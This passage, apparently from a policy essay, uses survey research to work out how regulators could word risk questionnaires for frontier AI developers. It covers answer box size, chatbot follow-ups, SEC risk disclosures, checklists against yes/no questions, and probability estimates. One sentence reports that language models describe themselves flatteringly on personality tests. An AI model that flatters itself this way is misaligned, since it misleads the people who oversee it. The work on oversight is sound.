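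Students who replied early wrote no more in the larger box. Those who replied after the median date were probably less motivated. They wrote three to seven more words in the larger box in all four comparisons, but raised significantly more themes in only two.

Telling students at the start of a question that it was very important to the research had a bigger effect. With this statement, late responders wrote 37 words on average instead of 23, and mentioned 2.8 themes instead of 2.2. Early responders wrote 37 words instead of 28, with no significant rise in themes. Late responders used about 10 words per theme without the statement, but the extra 14 words added only 0.6 of a theme, or about 24 words per theme.

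The results were also uneven. On another question, the same kind of sentence lengthened answers in a small box but made no significant difference in a large one. An introduction that also asked students to take their time increased skipping by four to six percentage points in the 2004 survey, but a similar one in 2006 reduced it by about six points among early responders.

Zuell, Menold and Koerber (2015), in *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse*, found that a motivating text got more students to answer, whatever the size of the answer box. Fewer students answered when the box was large, with or without the text, presumably because a big empty space looks like a lot of work.

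Large boxes can also lead people to misread the question. Behr, Bandilla and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive probes in web surveys*, asked 3,695 people in six countries which type of immigrants they had in mind when they answered an earlier question. A few words would have been enough. Some people saw a small box, and others saw the large box that the survey also used when asking them to explain their answers. Among people who had given four or five explanations, 26% of those with the large box wrote their opinion of immigrants instead of naming a type, compared with 9% of those with the small box. Among people who had given one explanation or none, the figures were 8.9% and 6.5%.

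Behr and colleagues don't think these people were lazy, since writing an opinion takes effort. They had probably learned what the large box was for and stopped reading the questions closely. People like to give opinions on immigration, so the effect may be smaller for other topics. But a risk form with the same large box under every question could cause the same mistake. A company that has described its policies five times may describe them again when the sixth question asks who ran the test.

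In older experiments, Charles Cannell and his colleagues gave people more explicit help. Interviewers asked them to think carefully, take their time, check their records and promise to answer accurately, and commented on hasty answers. In a health survey, according to Kalton and Schuman, the combination increased the number of items in open answers by about a fifth and roughly tripled the checking of outside sources. In a small study of media habits, people who received this treatment reported reading 2.9 books in three months, compared with 5.3 in the control group, and more of them admitted to watching television the day before. Nobody could check these reports, but they were less flattering than the control group's, which isn't necessarily true of longer answers.

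All of these experiments involved individuals with little to lose. A regulator's form already looks important, so a sentence saying so may add little. Stating which decision depends on the answer and which records the company should consult would probably be more useful, though even that could make a company with bad results more guarded.

### Follow-up questions from people and machines

An interviewer who hears "we tested it extensively" can ask how. A form can do something similar by adding a comment box to a closed question, but the box can lead people to skip the closed question or abandon the form. Luebker (2021), in *How Much is a Box?*, measured these effects among 22,306 users of a German salary comparison website. When the comment box appeared beside the closed question, about 3.7 people skipped the closed question for every useful comment the box attracted. When it appeared on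 the next page, only 0.2 additional people abandoned the survey per useful comment. A company can't abandon a compulsory form so easily, but it might write a comment and leave the closed question blank. The regulator can prevent that by requiring the closed answer first.

Language models can now tailor follow-up questions to each answer. The 2026 version of *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* describes a web survey of 1,800 people in which chatbots asked some participants to elaborate. *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews*, from the research organisation NORC, dates the experiment to May 2024 and reports that 1,200 people were in the comparison between follow-ups and no follow-ups. According to the 2025 version of the first paper, the follow-ups made answers substantially more specific and better explained, without making them less concise. But participants' vocabulary became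 no more varied, so they may have been expanding on their first thought rather than adding new ones.

More encouragingly, *From Prompts to Probes*, a smaller experiment with 151 participants, found that follow-ups that took account of the first answer made responses longer and richer in themes. In a larger trial, Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, 2,243 American adults discussed immigration and trade tariffs, some of them with a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. Those who used the chatbot gave more thoughtful answers, but explaining their reasons also seemed to make their opinions slightly more polarised. A company that has to justify a risk rating might likewise come to hold it more firmly. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) also warns that personalised follow-ups lengthen a survey and can overwhelm respondents.

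Today's models are much better than those of May 2024, and could easily flag an answer that mentions testers but not how many of them succeeded. But the person uploading an approved report may not know the answer to a follow-up question or have permission to give it. Follow-up questions would be more useful earlier, while the engineers who ran the tests are still drafting the report. A regulator could publish the questions its model is likely to generate, or let companies try the model on a draft. Officials could also use the model to draft a formal request for more information, which the company would find harder to ignore than a chatbot's question.

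### What companies write about risk when the law requires it

Publicly traded American companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since December 2005, most have had to include a "risk factors" section describing in open text what could go wrong with the business. These companies resemble frontier developers much more than students do, because they have lawyers and competitors and can be penalized for misleading readers about their risks.

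*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) tracks 10-K reports from 1996 to 2013. Their median length rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The reports also became less specific and harder to read, with more boilerplate, more text repeated from earlier years and from elsewhere in the same document, and a smaller share of hard information such as figures.

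Dyer and colleagues traced the growth with a program that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to appear together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all of the increase in length: risk factors, fair value (the estimated market price of assets) and internal controls. New requirements from the SEC and the body that sets accounting standards explained most of the growth. Nobody randomly exempted some companies from these rules, so the study can't show how the reports would have developed without them. Still, the findings don't seem encouraging for a regulator who plans to require more open text.

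The law helps explain the padding. Since 1995 it has protected companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements." Adding a warning costs a company almost nothing and could spare it an expensive lawsuit, so lawyers have good reason to add risks and little reason to delete any. The SEC had told companies not to list risks that could apply to anybody. In 2020 it also required companies that still included generic risks to put them at the end under a separate heading, and it required a short summary if the section ran to more than 15 pages. An AI regulator could copy the separate heading, which would at least help readers skip the generic risks.

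Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors. Investors can therefore learn something from the length of a disclosure, but they can't tell from it whether the company is being frank or its lawyers are being cautious.

The specificity of a risk disclosure tracks whether readers learned something from it, which word count doesn't. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to count the names of people, places and organisations in each report's risk section, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and financial analysts were better able to assess how risky those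 companies were. Companies that write specific disclosures may differ in other ways from those that write vague ones, so the wording may not have caused all of this.

A regulator would have to adapt the measure before using it on AI developers. The sentence "On 3 March, our safety board met in London to reaffirm our $10 million commitment" has 15 words and contains a date, a place and a sum of money, so it scores 3/15, or 20%. "Two of six testers got past the safeguards" is far more useful but scores zero, because it contains none of the things that Hope and colleagues counted. A version for risk reports would need to count test results, sample sizes, model versions and failures. If companies knew the formula, they would also learn to add irrelevant details to raise their scores.

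Researchers can use share prices to test quickly whether a disclosure gave investors new information. The AI Office has no such signal and would have to ask its own readers whether an answer changed what they did. SEC staff can also write to a company and ask for more detail, so even the companies that filed vague reports were under some outside pressure.

### When a language model writes the answer

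Length and polish used to be rough signs of effort, because a careless company was unlikely to spend a week writing twenty fluent pages. A language model can now produce those pages in minutes from a one-line instruction, but the regulator still has to read them.

Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that language models had helped to write up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. The share is probably higher now, and AI developers are unlikely to lag behind other businesses. However, press releases differ from compliance reports, and there is little direct evidence on machine-drafted risk disclosures.

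Survey researchers also worry that respondents will use a model to answer open questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) counts a respondent as using a model if it helped with at least one open answer, even if it only tidied the grammar. One experimental condition doubles the survey from five minutes to ten, to test the hypothesis that longer surveys encourage people to use a model. Another disables copying and pasting. Neither keeping the form short nor disabling pasting would make much sense for a developer, which drafts its report in its own software over several weeks and has legitimate reasons to use a model.

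A model with access to a company's test records could even improve the answers by finding the dull failure that an engineer forgot, gathering results from several teams and flagging where the draft contradicts last quarter's report. But a model without those records can write something that looks much the same. It can describe testing as rigorous and multilayered, though it can't accurately report that two of six testers succeeded unless someone supplies that result.

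Machine drafting also makes boilerplate harder to recognise. The usual measures are based on phrases that recur in many companies' reports, or in the same company's report from a year earlier. A model can reword an old paragraph so that no phrase matches but the content is the same. Two companies with different practices may also use similar wording because they used similar models. Similar wording across companies is therefore weaker evidence of empty compliance than it used to be, and a regulator should compare the facts in the answers instead.

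An official could also use a model to reduce a long risk report to its factual claims and see how many are left. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used ChatGPT to summarise corporate disclosures. The summaries were much shorter, and their tone explained share price reactions better than the tone of the originals. The official should still check the original report before concluding that something is missing, because a summary can omit an important sentence.

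### Which open prompts to use

The wording of the request can matter more than the space for the reply. Xu, van den Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Response Quality of Open-Ended Questions in a Demographic Web Survey*, asked 433 Dutch women how certain they were about having children, then randomly gave them one of several follow-ups. Women asked to "tell us more" wrote 21 words on average, while those asked for their three main reasons wrote 14. But answers to the three-reasons request had more content words per clause (3.3 against 2.2), and fewer were empty (5.4% against 11%). One woman gave three reasons in a couple of dozen words, while a longer answer from another woman gave only one.

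Separate boxes help in a similar way. Meitinger and Kunz (2024), in *Visual Design and Cognition in List-Style Open-Ended Questions in Web Probing*, found that several small boxes drew more themes and a wider variety of them than one large box. The answers were also more concise, and people were no more likely to skip the question. A risk form should let developers add boxes, because a form with only three would let a developer with seven failures leave out four.

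These results favour asking for something countable over asking for a description. The wordings below apply this to safeguard testing.

| Prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Describe your approach to testing safeguards." | Avoid it. A company can answer with policy alone, at any length, and a model can write the answer without seeing a test result. |
| "Please tell us more about your testing." | Avoid it. Xu and colleagues got longer answers this way, but also more empty ones. |
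| "List each attack that got past the safeguards. Use one box per attack, and add boxes as needed." | Use it. Separate boxes drew more points in Meitinger and Kunz's experiment, and an official can count the entries. |
| "Which test result most worried the people who ran the tests, and what did the company do about it?" | Worth trying. It asks for one event and one decision, but no experiment has tested it on companies with something to hide. |
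| "Are there any other risks?" | Replace it with a narrower question, such as "Which risk did your staff discuss that this form doesn't mention?" |

The open questions should come early. *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality* (Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann, 2020) analysed 29 web surveys and found that the later an open question appeared, the fewer interpretable answers it received. Fatigue should matter less to a company, but Pew Research Center also warns that people answering an open question tend to repeat ideas from the closed questions before it. A regulator should therefore ask about unfamiliar dangers before listing familiar ones, ideally on a page that the company has to submit before it can open the next.

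## Do checklists and forced yes or no questions produce truer answers?

After a developer has described its safeguard failures in its own words, a list can remind it of any it forgot. The regulator can present the list as a checklist or as forced yes-or-no questions. Experiments since the 1990s show fairly consistently that people say yes more often when they have to answer every item. Whether the extra yes answers are true is much less certain, and probably depends on whether a yes makes the respondent look good or bad.

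### Forced choice gets more yes answers

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compared the two formats 16 times across two web surveys and a paper survey of students at Washington State University. Students given a select-all list marked an average of 4.1 options per question, while those who had to answer yes or no to every item said yes to 5.0. Students chose more options under forced choice in all 16 comparisons, and 15 of the differences were statistically significant.

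The likely reason is that a checklist lets people stop early. In the web surveys, students spent about two and a half times as long on the forced-choice questions, probably more than the extra clicks alone would take. Students who rushed through the checklists tended to favour options near the top. Students who spent longer than average on the checklists ticked 5.6 options, and the rest ticked 3.7. Smyth and colleagues see the higher count as a sign of more careful reading, though ticking more boxes also takes longer.

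The effect extends beyond American students. Thomas and Klein, in *Merely Incidental?*, ran five web experiments, one with 25,800 people in eight countries, where forced choice raised the average share of yes answers by 8.2 percentage points. Erikawa and Yamada (2015), in *Effect of question formats on item endorsement rates in Web surveys*, found the same pattern among 1,559 adults in the Tokyo area.

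Long checklists may be worse than short ones. In one of Thomas and Klein's experiments, people given a checklist of five convenience-store products ticked 2.28 of them on average. When the same five were part of a longer checklist, people ticked only 2.04 of them. With forced choice, the length of the list made no significant difference. A list of possible AI risks or attacks could easily run to dozens of items, so this result is a point in favour of forced choice.

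The gap varies with the question. *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options* (Kaplan, Yu and Williams, 2025) compared the formats among 1,008 people for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| What the question was about | Extra yes answers with forced choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Opinions about surveys | 15.0 |
| What people did when they last looked for work | 10.6 |
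| Appliances that came with their home | 7.7 |
| Apps they had used to buy things | 3.2 |

In a study of web and telephone surveys, Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) found a similar contrast among students who answered online. Students said they were fans of 3.1 of the university's 15 sports on average with a checklist, compared with 4.7 under forced choice. But the format made almost no difference to how many of 13 possessions they said they had. Students know whether they have a car, but they have to decide what counts as being a fan. "Are your safeguards strong?" is more like the sports question, while "Did a tester obtain instructions for making a nerve agent?" is more like the possessions question, so its answer should depend less on the format.

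Some researchers have found no significant effect. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports two small surveys about which websites people had used. When both formats appeared as grids, people said yes to 54% of the sites in each. When the yes-or-no questions appeared one at a time, the two formats differed by 3.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The article suggests that grids might explain why some earlier gaps were small, but Thomas and Klein also used grids and found clear differences. A simpler explanation is that each list had only four or six famous websites, so people had little to overlook.

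Participants in those two surveys strongly preferred select-all lists. Their preference matters to a company that pays volunteers to answer surveys, but much less to a regulator whose form is compulsory.

### Are the extra yes answers true?

The Pew Research Center argued that forced yes or no questions produce truer answers than checklists, and now uses them in its online surveys whenever it can. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes the experiment behind this policy. Pew asked 4,581 American adults whether they or their families had been through any of 12 bad experiences, such as bankruptcy. Forced yes or no questions produced more yes answers for every item. Pew reported an average difference of 8 percentage points, though averaging the published percentages gives about 7. For example, 63% of people who got the yes or no questions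 said that they or a relative had lost a job and struggled to find another, compared with 51% of those who got a checklist.

Pew didn't check these answers against records. It reasoned that people are more likely to hide a bad experience than to invent one, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. This is plausible, but the results for individual questions don't suggest that forced choice made people more willing to admit embarrassing things. The largest increase, from 36% to 52%, was for having been overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman, which isn't very embarrassing and is partly a matter of opinion. Reports of addiction treatment, for the respondent or a close relative, rose only from 28% to 32%.

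The format may therefore have helped people remember or reconsider more than it helped them admit things. It could similarly help an engineer who has forgotten a failed test. Pew's experiment provides little evidence about a company that remembers the test and would rather not mention it.

Better memory is a weaker explanation for the results of an earlier Pew experiment, which asked 4,867 adults which of several traits described them. When the statement "honor and duty are my core values" was on a select-all list, 44% chose it. When people had to answer yes or no, 78% said yes. A checklist might cause someone to overlook a dishonest mechanic, but it is unlikely to make a third of Americans overlook their own core values. Lau and Kennedy say the reason for the gap is unclear, and note that vague attitudes are more sensitive to question format than concrete events are.

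Two other explanations are the wish to look good and acquiescence. Survey researchers can measure acquiescence by asking half the respondents whether a claim is true and the other half whether its opposite is true. If most people in both halves say yes, some must be agreeing out of habit. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes how Hill and Roberts (2023) used this method to show that acquiescence inflates estimates of how many people believe in conspiracy theories. It also traces one pattern in their data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. A developer's compliance staff are unlikely to click yes at random to collect a small payment, so they may acquiesce less than members of an online survey panel, but they have a much stronger reason to look good.

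Smyth and colleagues tested for acquiescence in their 2006 study by adding "don't know" or "neutral" to the yes-or-no options on two questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new option should have reduced yes answers, but it didn't. This is reassuring, though the questions were about the campus and university sports, where students had little to gain from a false yes.

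Kaplan and colleagues included an invented app, "Ksmt", in their list of apps. Nobody could have used it, so every yes was false. An invented item can reveal carelessness, but it can't show whether someone who ticked Airbnb had really used Airbnb, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't know the true answers to their questions. A regulator could include a fictitious testing standard in a list of real ones, but a developer's lawyers would probably look it up, and companies that discovered the trick might trust the form less.

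In *Note to Reviewer* (2024), Kaplan describes a planned follow-up with 3,000 people that would ask half to choose the statements that reflect their views and half to choose those that do not. The results don't seem to be public yet. Kaplan also concedes that explanations of which format is more accurate are "speculative at best" without studies that check answers against the truth.

### Questions about good news and bad news

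None of these experiments involved a company describing its own safety, so their implications for frontier developers are an inference. Suppose a form asks "Do you have safeguards against this risk?" and "Did any safeguard fail in testing?" Acquiescence pushes the developer towards yes on both questions. The wish to look good also pushes it towards yes on the first, but towards no on the second, and few companies would invent a failure. An extra yes about failures is therefore more believable than an extra yes about safeguards.

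Suppose a form lists 20 safeguards and the developer has 10 of them. On a checklist, the developer ticks eight and forgets two. When it has to answer yes or no to every item, it remembers those two but also says yes to four safeguards that exist only in a draft policy. The form also lists 20 kinds of attack, 10 of which succeeded in testing. The developer ticks six of them on a checklist and admits nine when it has to answer every item.

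| | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| True number, out of 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Ticks on the checklist | 8 | 6 |
| Yes answers with forced choice | 14 | 9 |
| Correct items on the checklist, counting a blank as no | 18 | 16 |
| Correct items with forced choice | 16 | 19 |

The numbers are made up, but they show why a regulator can't judge a format by how many yes answers it gets. Forced choice produced more yes answers on both lists, but it made the answers about safeguards less accurate and the answers about attacks more accurate.

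Forced choice could also affect a company that is deliberately hiding a safeguard failure. On a checklist, the company can leave a box blank and later call it an oversight. With forced choice, it has to write "no" to keep the failure hidden, and that false statement may be illegal. Some companies would probably admit the failure instead, while others would ask their lawyers whether the result counts as a "failure". The form should define the word, for example as a tester obtaining an answer that the safeguard was meant to block. It should also ask how many tests the company ran, because a company that tested nothing can truthfully say that nothing failed.

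### What AI researchers tick

Large AI conferences require researchers to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. These checklists are probably the large body of evidence most similar to a frontier developer's self-assessment, since the researchers work in the same field and answering yes usually makes them look more responsible.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences on natural language processing (getting computers to work with human language) in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to say whether their papers included details that others would need to repeat the work, such as the size of each model and how long it took to run. They answered yes to 62.7% of the items.

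Conference acceptance rates rose with the number of yes answers, but papers with a yes for every item fell below that trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked yes throughout just to get past the checklist. Of all submissions, 848 (8.2%) had the same answer for every item, and 664 of those were all yes.

One item on the checklist served as an attention check by asking whether the paper clearly described its model or method. Almost every paper does, and 96.3% of the answers were yes. The item could expose authors who carelessly ticked "no" or "not applicable" all the way down, but not those who ticked "yes" all the way down. A form needs at least one item whose correct answer is no to catch people who say yes to everything.

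*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports a similar link between yes answers and acceptance at NeurIPS 2019, a major AI conference. Careful researchers probably write better papers and also have more to report, so the link doesn't show that ticking yes gets a paper accepted. But an author who hears about it has a reason to tick yes when in doubt, as does a developer that expects a regulator to count its safeguards.

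NeurIPS also offers a rare case where outsiders checked a flattering answer. In 2019, according to Magnusson and colleagues, 38.8% of submissions claimed to make their code available. When at least one reviewer checked, the figure fell to 27.7%, so more than a quarter of the claims didn't hold up. Some of those authors may have been planning to release their code later, as authors at other conferences said in their comments. Organisations answering the Hiroshima questionnaire also blurred plans and current practice. Asking "Is the code available to reviewers today?" would have left less room for that ambiguity.

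The checklists may still have done some good. Eight of ten items were more common in accepted papers after the conferences introduced the checklist than in a sample of 50 papers from 2018. However, researchers checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures are self-reported, so part of the improvement may come from authors overstating what their papers did.

### Explaining a no

A newer checklist also covers ethics and requires authors to explain some answers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied 73,922 answers from the 3,214 papers in two tracks of the EMNLP 2025 conference. Authors had to answer 23 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and were supposed to explain a "no" to a detailed question.

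In the main track, 44.9% of the 2,074 explanations for a "no" were brief or empty. Only 213, about one in ten, were empty. Jinnath and Zhao classed an explanation as brief if it had ten words or fewer and as adequate if it had more. They acknowledge that a short explanation can be good.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for future checklists, but on a risk form that would reward padding. A ten-word minimum, for example, would accept "We tested our safeguards extensively before release, and they proved robust" but reject "Two of six testers got past the safeguards." A requirement to state a particular fact, such as who decided not to run a test and why, would be harder to satisfy with padding.

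The study also found contradictions. For example, some authors said that they hadn't used human participants or annotators, then answered yes to a question about how they had recruited them. According to the paper's summary, 6% of all checklists contained a contradiction of this kind, but the figures in its detailed results are 15.5% for the main track and 18.1% for the other. Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the detailed questions once an author answers no to the general one. This would prevent contradictions, but if the general "no" was the mistake, the regulator would lose both the detailed answers and the clue that something was wrong. Highlighting the conflict and asking the company to resolve it would be safer.

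When authors answered yes, they had to name the section of the paper that covered the topic. Many named the same sections repeatedly. In the most extreme checklist, more than 40 references pointed to fewer than five sections. One section can legitimately answer several questions, and Jinnath and Zhao didn't systematically check whether the sections contained what the authors claimed. But they found authors who cited their "Limitations" section for the question about potential risks, though it covered only technical details. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for a page number and the sentence that answers the question.

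Academic authors often fill in the checklist just before a deadline, and nobody fines them for a wrong answer. A frontier developer has more time and more to lose, so it will probably contradict itself less often. But its flattering claims may not be any more accurate, because it also has more to gain from them.

### "Not applicable" and "don't know"

When Smyth and colleagues added "neutral" to their question about university sports, the new option mostly drew students who would otherwise have said no, so some of the original "no" answers had apparently meant "not really sure". On a risk form with only two options, a "no" could likewise mean that nobody ran the test.

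Blanks on a checklist are even harder to interpret, because a blank that means "none" looks the same as a skipped question. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that both occur. On the question about apps, 14.9% of people given a select-all list ticked nothing, and 16.0% of those given forced choice said no to every app, so most of the blanks probably meant "none". On the question about looking for work, 4.8% of the select-all group ticked nothing, but only 0.8% of the forced-choice group said no to everything, while 5.3% skipped the whole question, so most of those blanks were probably skips.

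But a third option can also become the easiest answer to give. On the EMNLP checklist, authors had to explain a "no" to a detailed question but could choose "not applicable" without giving a reason. They chose it for 30.9% of main-track answers, compared with 11.3% for "no". One mandatory question was whether the paper discussed any potential risks of the work. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed such risks, yet they count only 223 "no" answers that required an explanation among the 1,809 main-track papers. Most of the other authors who dismissed risks presumably chose "not applicable". That answer may be reasonable for some papers, such as one on medieval grammar, but nobody can tell whether it is without a reason.

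Magnusson and colleagues studied four conferences, one of which let authors leave checklist items blank. At that conference, 7.2% of submissions left the entire checklist blank. They suggest that some careless authors may have left items blank instead of answering yes. If so, the effect was small, because 6.4% still answered yes to everything, which is within the range of 4.5% to 7.3% at the other three conferences.

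A risk form should replace the single "not applicable" box with options that have different consequences: "we didn't test this", "we tested it but the result was unclear" and "this can't happen with our model, because...". Each of these, like a yes or a no, should require a reason, or the company will drift towards whichever answer takes the least work. The form should also offer "don't know", with a space to name the person or team who would know, so that the regulator can ask them next.

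### Scales that describe a practice

Many questionnaires ask respondents how strongly they agree with a statement such as "Our safeguards are robust." This format encourages people to agree regardless of the content, and two companies that both "strongly agree" may mean different things. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) found that agree/disagree questions produced lower-quality answers than questions whose options named the thing being measured. Pew applied the same principle when it replaced a plain "Yes" with "Yes, has happened to me".

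Anchored scales, like those in the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, go further by describing a concrete practice or result in each option. A regulator asking about safeguards might offer these:

- Nobody has tried to break the safeguards on the current version.
- Testers got past them, and at least one method still works.
- Testers got past them, and we have changed the safeguards but haven't repeated the tests.
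- Testers got past them, and every successful method failed when we repeated the tests.
- Testers tried and none of them succeeded.

This question doesn't ask the company to agree with a statement, and an inspector could check whichever option the company picks. Companies can also admit more easily that one method still works when the form treats this as an ordinary answer. However, a company may pick the last option because its safeguards are excellent or because its testers were poor, so the form also needs to ask who the testers were and how long they tried. A company could still pick a better option than it deserves. The research on wording mostly concerns opinions, and doesn't show that a descriptive scale would stop an organisation from lying about its record.

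The order of the options could affect answers a little. When Pew gave people a select-all list of traits, 57% chose whichever trait came first and 42% chose whichever came last. A company will probably read its options more carefully than Pew's respondents did, but putting the least flattering option first takes no extra work.

### The other kind of forced choice

Psychologists also use "forced choice" to mean choosing between statements rather than answering yes or no. A personality test for job applicants might ask whether "I finish what I start" or "I get on well with people" describes the applicant better. Both statements are flattering, so the applicant can't look good by agreeing with everything. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) cites several comparisons and reviews of how well this resists faking. Broadly, the format makes faking harder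 but doesn't prevent it, because an applicant can still guess which quality the employer wants more. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applies a version of the format to language models, which also tend to describe themselves flatteringly on personality tests.

The research on faking covered this format but not yes-or-no questions, which were studied in separate experiments that didn't use this format. A regulator who reads that "forced choice reduces faking" therefore shouldn't conclude that yes-or-no boxes will do the same.

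A risk form could make the developer choose between two equally unflattering statements. For example, it might ask whether the developer's filters are worse at catching attacks in languages other than English or attacks spread over several conversations. The developer couldn't claim to be perfect, and an inspector could use the answer to decide where to look first. But the answer would only compare the developer's weaknesses with one another, so a company with excellent filters and a company with terrible ones could give the same answer. A developer whose filters are equally good at both would also have to state something untrue on an official form. The question would work better in a conversation with the engineers, who could explain why neither answer fits.

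## Should the form ask for probabilities and other numbers?

A percentage would distinguish those two companies if, for example, forbidden requests got past one company's filters in 1% of attempts and past the other's in 60%. But regulators also want numbers that nobody has measured, such as the probability that a model will help someone kill 100 people next year. A measured rate and an estimated probability look alike on a form, and a reader may trust them equally.

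A company gets a measured quantity, such as a failure rate or hours of testing, by counting, so an inspector with the logs can repeat the count. A judged quantity is an opinion expressed as a number, so the logs contain no correct value to check it against.

### What a measured number leaves out

Suppose a company tests its safeguards in two ways. Software sends 10,000 forbidden requests and gets 30 harmful answers, a failure rate of 0.3%. Six skilled testers then spend a week each on the same model, and two succeed, a rate of 33%. Both figures are accurate, but a company that has to give "the failure rate" will probably choose 0.3%. For each kind of test, the form should ask for the number of attempts, the number of successes and a description of who made the attempts.

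A result of zero successful attacks is especially hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If ten attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. After 1,000 failures, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.3%. The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and resemble what real attackers would try, so 1,000 versions of the same prompt would be much less reassuring.

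Incident counts have a different weakness. Companies find more incidents when they look harder, so a developer that reports 40 may be monitoring its model better than one that reports two. A regulator can't compare the counts without knowing how much of its model's use each company monitors.

### Is a guess better than an adjective?

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, they can do this with a word such as "moderate", or with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

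Words are easier to write than numbers but much harder to compare. One company may use "unlikely" for a chance of one in five and another for one in 1,000, and neither has said anything false. A company could also write "unlikely" in both January and July, even if its staff had come to think the risk was ten times higher. If it had to report 0.1% and then 1%, an official would know to ask what had changed. Numbers also let someone check later how accurate the forecasts were, at least for events that happen often enough.

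The main objection is false precision. An analyst might divide a biological attack into five steps: someone tries to make a weapon, gets past the model's safeguards, receives advice that works, produces the weapon and releases it effectively. Suppose the analyst thinks each step has a 10% to 30% chance of happening if the previous ones have. Multiplying the five low figures gives one in 100,000, and multiplying the five high figures gives about one in 400, which is 243 times as high. The truth probably isn't at either extreme, but if the same cautious or optimistic person makes all five guesses, the errors will tend to point the same way. If the company reports only "0.01%", readers can't see this range or the guesses behind it.

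Such estimates also have no track record. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but nobody has observed enough AI-assisted catastrophes to know who is good at predicting them.

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how such numbers can still be useful. It asked specialists in biology and biosecurity for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Nobody can say whether 0.3% is right, but a regulator can learn from the fivefold increase which capability the specialists worry about. Most of them also expected that models would not reach that level until after 2030. Unlike the estimate of epidemic risk, which may never be checkable, this forecast could be checked within months, and later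 testing suggested that one model might already have reached that level.

### Rounding, fifty-fifty and anchors

People misstate probabilities even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. They round, for example to multiples of five or ten, which matters little at 40% but a lot near zero, where most catastrophic risks are. A risk of 0.2% and a risk of 2% might both be reported as 1%. People also often say 50% when they mean they have no idea. An official who took that answer literally would think the company considered a disaster as likely as not.

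A third error is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. On a risk form, the anchor could be last quarter's estimate or a threshold printed in the instructions.

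Ranges help with the first two errors. An answer of "between 5% and 60%" shows how uncertain the company is, while "50%" alone does not. For very small risks, the form can offer steps such as one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so that companies don't round them to zero. But people tend to make their ranges too narrow, and both ends of a range can be close to the same anchor. A regulator might learn more from the lowest, middle and highest estimates of the company's experts, and the number of experts asked.

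Asking for the method can reduce anchoring if the method requires those experts to write down their estimates before they see one another's answers or the previous report. The Code already requires signatories to justify one estimate based on judgment, namely when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier (a level of dangerous capability) that any of their models has reached. They can answer with a range of dates or a probability distribution, and their justification must include their assumptions and uncertainties.

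These remedies come from research on individuals, and nobody seems to have tested them on AI developers. They also deal only with honest mistakes.

### Can a scoring rule keep a company honest?

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts, which researchers now use for many other predictions:

**penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²**

A reported probability can be scored by squaring its difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose a developer privately believes there is a 20% chance that outsiders will get past its safeguards within 90 days of release. If it reports 20%, it has a 20% chance of a penalty of 0.64 and an 80% chance of a penalty of 0.04, so its expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

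| Reported probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the true belief) | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 |
| 9% | 0.8281 | 0.0081 | 0.1721 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |

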